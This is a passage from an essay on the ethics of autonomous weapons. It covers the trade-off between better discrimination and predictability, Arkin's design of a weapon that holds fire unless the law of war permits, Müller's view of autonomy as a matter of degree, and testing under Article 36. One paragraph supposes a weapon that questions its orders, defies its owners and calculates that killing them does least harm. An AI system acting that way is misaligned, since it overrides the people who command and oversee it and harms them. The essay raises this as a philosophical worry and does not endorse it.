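| Explaining and revising | Perhaps shared | Less likely | Close to a moral agent | No | Partly |
| Motives nobody assigned | Shared only if it can reflect on them | Depends on the motive | Yes, but perhaps not a moral one | No | Not established |

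The worry about special wrongs applies mainly to weapons in the middle of the table, which can choose but can't care about what they choose. A mine chooses nothing, and a weapon near the bottom might consider its victims much as a good soldier would.

### Better judges are harder to predict

Suppose an officer can send either of two drones to a field that contains ten tanks. One attacks anything that its classifier scores above the threshold. The other also holds fire if a crew seems to be giving up or children seem to be playing on a tank. The second clearly discriminates better, and the Marine colonel in Somalia would have preferred it. But neither the officer nor the infantry who have to cross the field afterwards can predict which of the ten tanks the second drone will destroy.

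Bellaby thinks the problem has no solution. If a weapon can act only within its programming, people remain responsible for killings they neither controlled nor foresaw. If it can really question its orders, it may defy its owners, and no army could rely on it. He imagines a weapon that values every life equally. It would have no reason to prefer the side that built it, and it might calculate that killing its owners would do the least harm.

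Müller's view that autonomy comes in degrees suggests that there is room between a machine that can't question anything and one that questions everything. Soldiers can refuse orders, and armies rely on them anyway, partly because soldiers differ from one another. If one soldier in a thousand draws a mad conclusion from a moral principle, the other 999 can stop him, but a thousand drones running the same model might all draw that conclusion at the same time. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) argues that greater intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty, and that programming such machines to make moral decisions reliably will be hard whether or not they are conscious.

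Arkin proposes using the machine's ethics only to stop it from firing. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* describes a weapon that can't fire unless the action satisfies the law of war and the rules for the mission. When in doubt it holds fire, though a human operator can override it. The essay gives the example of the American attack in October 2015 on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. A drone built to Arkin's design would have had the hospital's coordinates on its list of forbidden targets and would not have fired unless someone overrode it. Refusing would have required no judgement, and the patients would have been just as safe whether the refusal came from judgement or from a sensor.

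A brake also makes unpredictability less dangerous because it can only prevent attacks, like the classifier added to a mine that kept its pressure plate. But a drone guarding a village still does harm if it wrongly holds fire while gunmen approach, and a weapon that plans can do harm on the way to its target without firing.

Müller is hopeful for a different reason. He doesn't want the weapon to judge much. Like Burri, he would have the commander do the moral thinking beforehand, for example by releasing the weapon over an area of ocean where only the enemy's navy is likely to be. Müller argues, as does DKI APCSS, that the weapon's records would help investigators, and he thinks they would also prevent some wrongful killings. He compares this with police officers, who he says commit fewer crimes when they have to film themselves. Later trials of police cameras have had mixed results, so the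 records may help investigators more than they improve conduct.

The essay's own proposal goes further than either. Engineers would add to Arkin's rules a system that learns habits of moral response, somewhat as a child does. States would then test the weapon in realistic scenarios under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. This fits the principle of testing behaviour instead of trusting explanations. But these tests would show only how the weapon behaved in scenarios that somebody had thought of, and the moral habits were meant to cover situations that nobody had anticipated.

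How much this matters depends on the weapon's job. The essay contrasts the British Brimstone missile, which can find its own target inside a set area and needs only to tell tanks from cars, with a robot sentry at a checkpoint. The sentry has to judge whether a driver who doesn't stop is frightened or a bomber, and no officer could write down in advance everything that should count in that judgment. Even Müller expected in 2016 that distinguishing individual combatants from civilians would remain very difficult for some time.
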